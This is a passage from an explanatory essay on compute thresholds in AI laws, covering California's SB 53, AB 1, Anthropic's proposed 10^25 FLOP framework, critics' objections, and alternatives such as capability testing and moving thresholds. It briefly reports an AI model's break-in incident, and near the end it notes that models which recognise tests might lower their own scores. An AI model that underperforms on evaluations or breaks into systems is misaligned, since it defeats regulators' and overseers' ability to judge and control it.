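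The compute threshold probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the main model involved, so outsiders can't rule out that it was below 10^26 FLOP. But the related attack on OpenAI's own systems involved a model from the GPT-6 Astra family, and estimates of Astra's training compute are far above California's threshold. OpenAI's revenue is also far above $500 million.

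California's response also points to the definition of harm. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. The governor's office summarises it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The main recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies, including developers that SB 53 leaves out, but SB 53 already covered OpenAI. Of the recommendations in the summary, only wider incident reporting addresses an attack that nobody had to report. The summary does not include a recommendation to lower the compute threshold.

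OpenAI drew a similar lesson and in August asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 also used a compute threshold, so Wiener is unlikely to be objecting to the one in SB 53.

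### Models that the threshold itself misses

The Hugging Face attack is therefore not evidence against using compute as a filter. The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is a better example of an incident that a compute threshold could miss. SB 53's reporting duty concerns frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and outside estimates put this model below that figure. If the estimates are right, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the break-in even under a much broader definition of harm.

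The same may be true of other Claude models from 2026. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier developer and has to publish its safety framework, but SB 53's rules on individual models don't cover its models below that threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway. Another developer with equally efficient methods could disclose little or nothing about a leading model.

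California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. Legislators did not foresee that a large company's leading models might also fall below the threshold.

Nobody can yet calculate how many dangerous models the thresholds miss. That would require a list of dangerous models compiled without regard to compute, and accurate compute figures for each. Neither is available, and the developers the laws are meant to check are the people best placed to supply them. The known cases show that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates frontier models from the rest. They don't show that the same is true of 10^25, because McCandlish said only that many of the year's Claude models used far less than 10^26.

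### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's June proposal would reduce such misses by lowering the compute threshold tenfold, and would use company size to limit false alarms. The rules would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and secure their systems, and the government could block a dangerous release.

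In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it translated the June framework into legislative language, in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, 100 times the proposed figure, and that established companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than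 small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is within reach of a startup. A training run of that size takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on the chips in the European Commission's example, running at half their peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $11 million, compared with $112 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The price will probably keep falling. Heim and Koessler also give falling prices as a reason to sometimes raise a threshold, because cheaper computing brings in developers who are less able to bear the regulatory burden.

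But few startups earn $500 million a year from AI, and one that spends $1 billion a year on research is not small. If the draft bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, it would exempt the small firms in Sacks's objection, however cheap computing becomes. The objection would still have some merit in the long run, because more companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows, and many of them might train models well behind the frontier. A company close to the limit would also have a reason to stay below it. Both are reasons to review the dollar figures regularly, and they would apply equally if the compute threshold were 10^26.

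Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since fixed costs are easier for a large company to bear than for a smaller rival. But a threshold of 10^26 would exclude most of its own models from 2026, while its proposal would include many of them. A law that covers the right developers can still require too little of them, and the harshest criticism of the draft bill from AI safety advocates concerned provisions other than coverage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves, that the government would have to go to court to block a model, and that the bill would override state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

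California may adopt the lower figure first. AB 1, which the state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place independent evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, says its meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier laboratories. Without that limit, the bill would cause more false alarms and make each one more expensive, because an evaluator inside a company costs much more than a published report.

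### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Testing what models can do would measure danger more directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is the better proxy for risk but point out that it is harder to measure and that developers can't measure it before training the model. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many startups, and that regulators would still need some rule for choosing which models to test.

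This last argument is too broad, because some tests are far cheaper than others. Startups could not afford trials with people or long investigations, but running 10,000 automated questions takes a negligible amount of computing, and a regulator could reasonably expect that of any serious developer. Regulators could therefore use compute as a filter before training and a cheap test of general ability as a filter after it. The test would catch distilled models, which a compute threshold misses. But a developer could deliberately lower a model's score to avoid regulation, and models that recognise tests might lower their own scores.

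Rules based on company size avoid the problem of algorithmic efficiency because better methods don't change a developer's finances. Anthropic suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending in an earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six criteria for scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP. A company would also have to control systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set.

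A startup with little revenue could release a dangerous open-weight model, which any rule that exempts small firms would miss. How a law combines its conditions therefore matters as much as the thresholds it sets. Suppose that a compute threshold misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, a revenue condition misses 10 per cent, and the misses are independent. A law that applies only when both conditions are met misses 28 per cent, while one that applies when either is met misses 2 per cent but also covers more harmless models. Anthropic's framework requires both, so it depends on the lower compute threshold to limit misses.

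A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. If the largest run is GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is now just below 10^26. It would miss most of the models that California's threshold misses, and it would keep rising while better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

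Hooker proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index is more promising than the percentile, which depends on which models the regulator counts. Anyone can publish hundreds of slightly altered copies of an existing model. A rule covering the top 5 per cent would catch 5 models in a year with 100 releases and 50 in a year with 1,000, even if the frontier companies released the same number in both. Developers would also not know until the end of the year whether their model was covered, so the rule would lose one of the main advantages of using compute.

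Pre-training loss is another possible filter. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers it promising as one of several measures for slowing AI development, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures. Like compute, pre-training loss would miss the gains from reasoning training.

According to Heim and Koessler, better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models it covers are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is a society better prepared for attacks. No formula can weigh these reasons against each other, so somebody needs the authority to decide. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without new legislation and mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition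 of a large developer, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the final law requires only a yearly reassessment. Changing the compute threshold still takes a new bill. California's lawmakers began revising the law less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).
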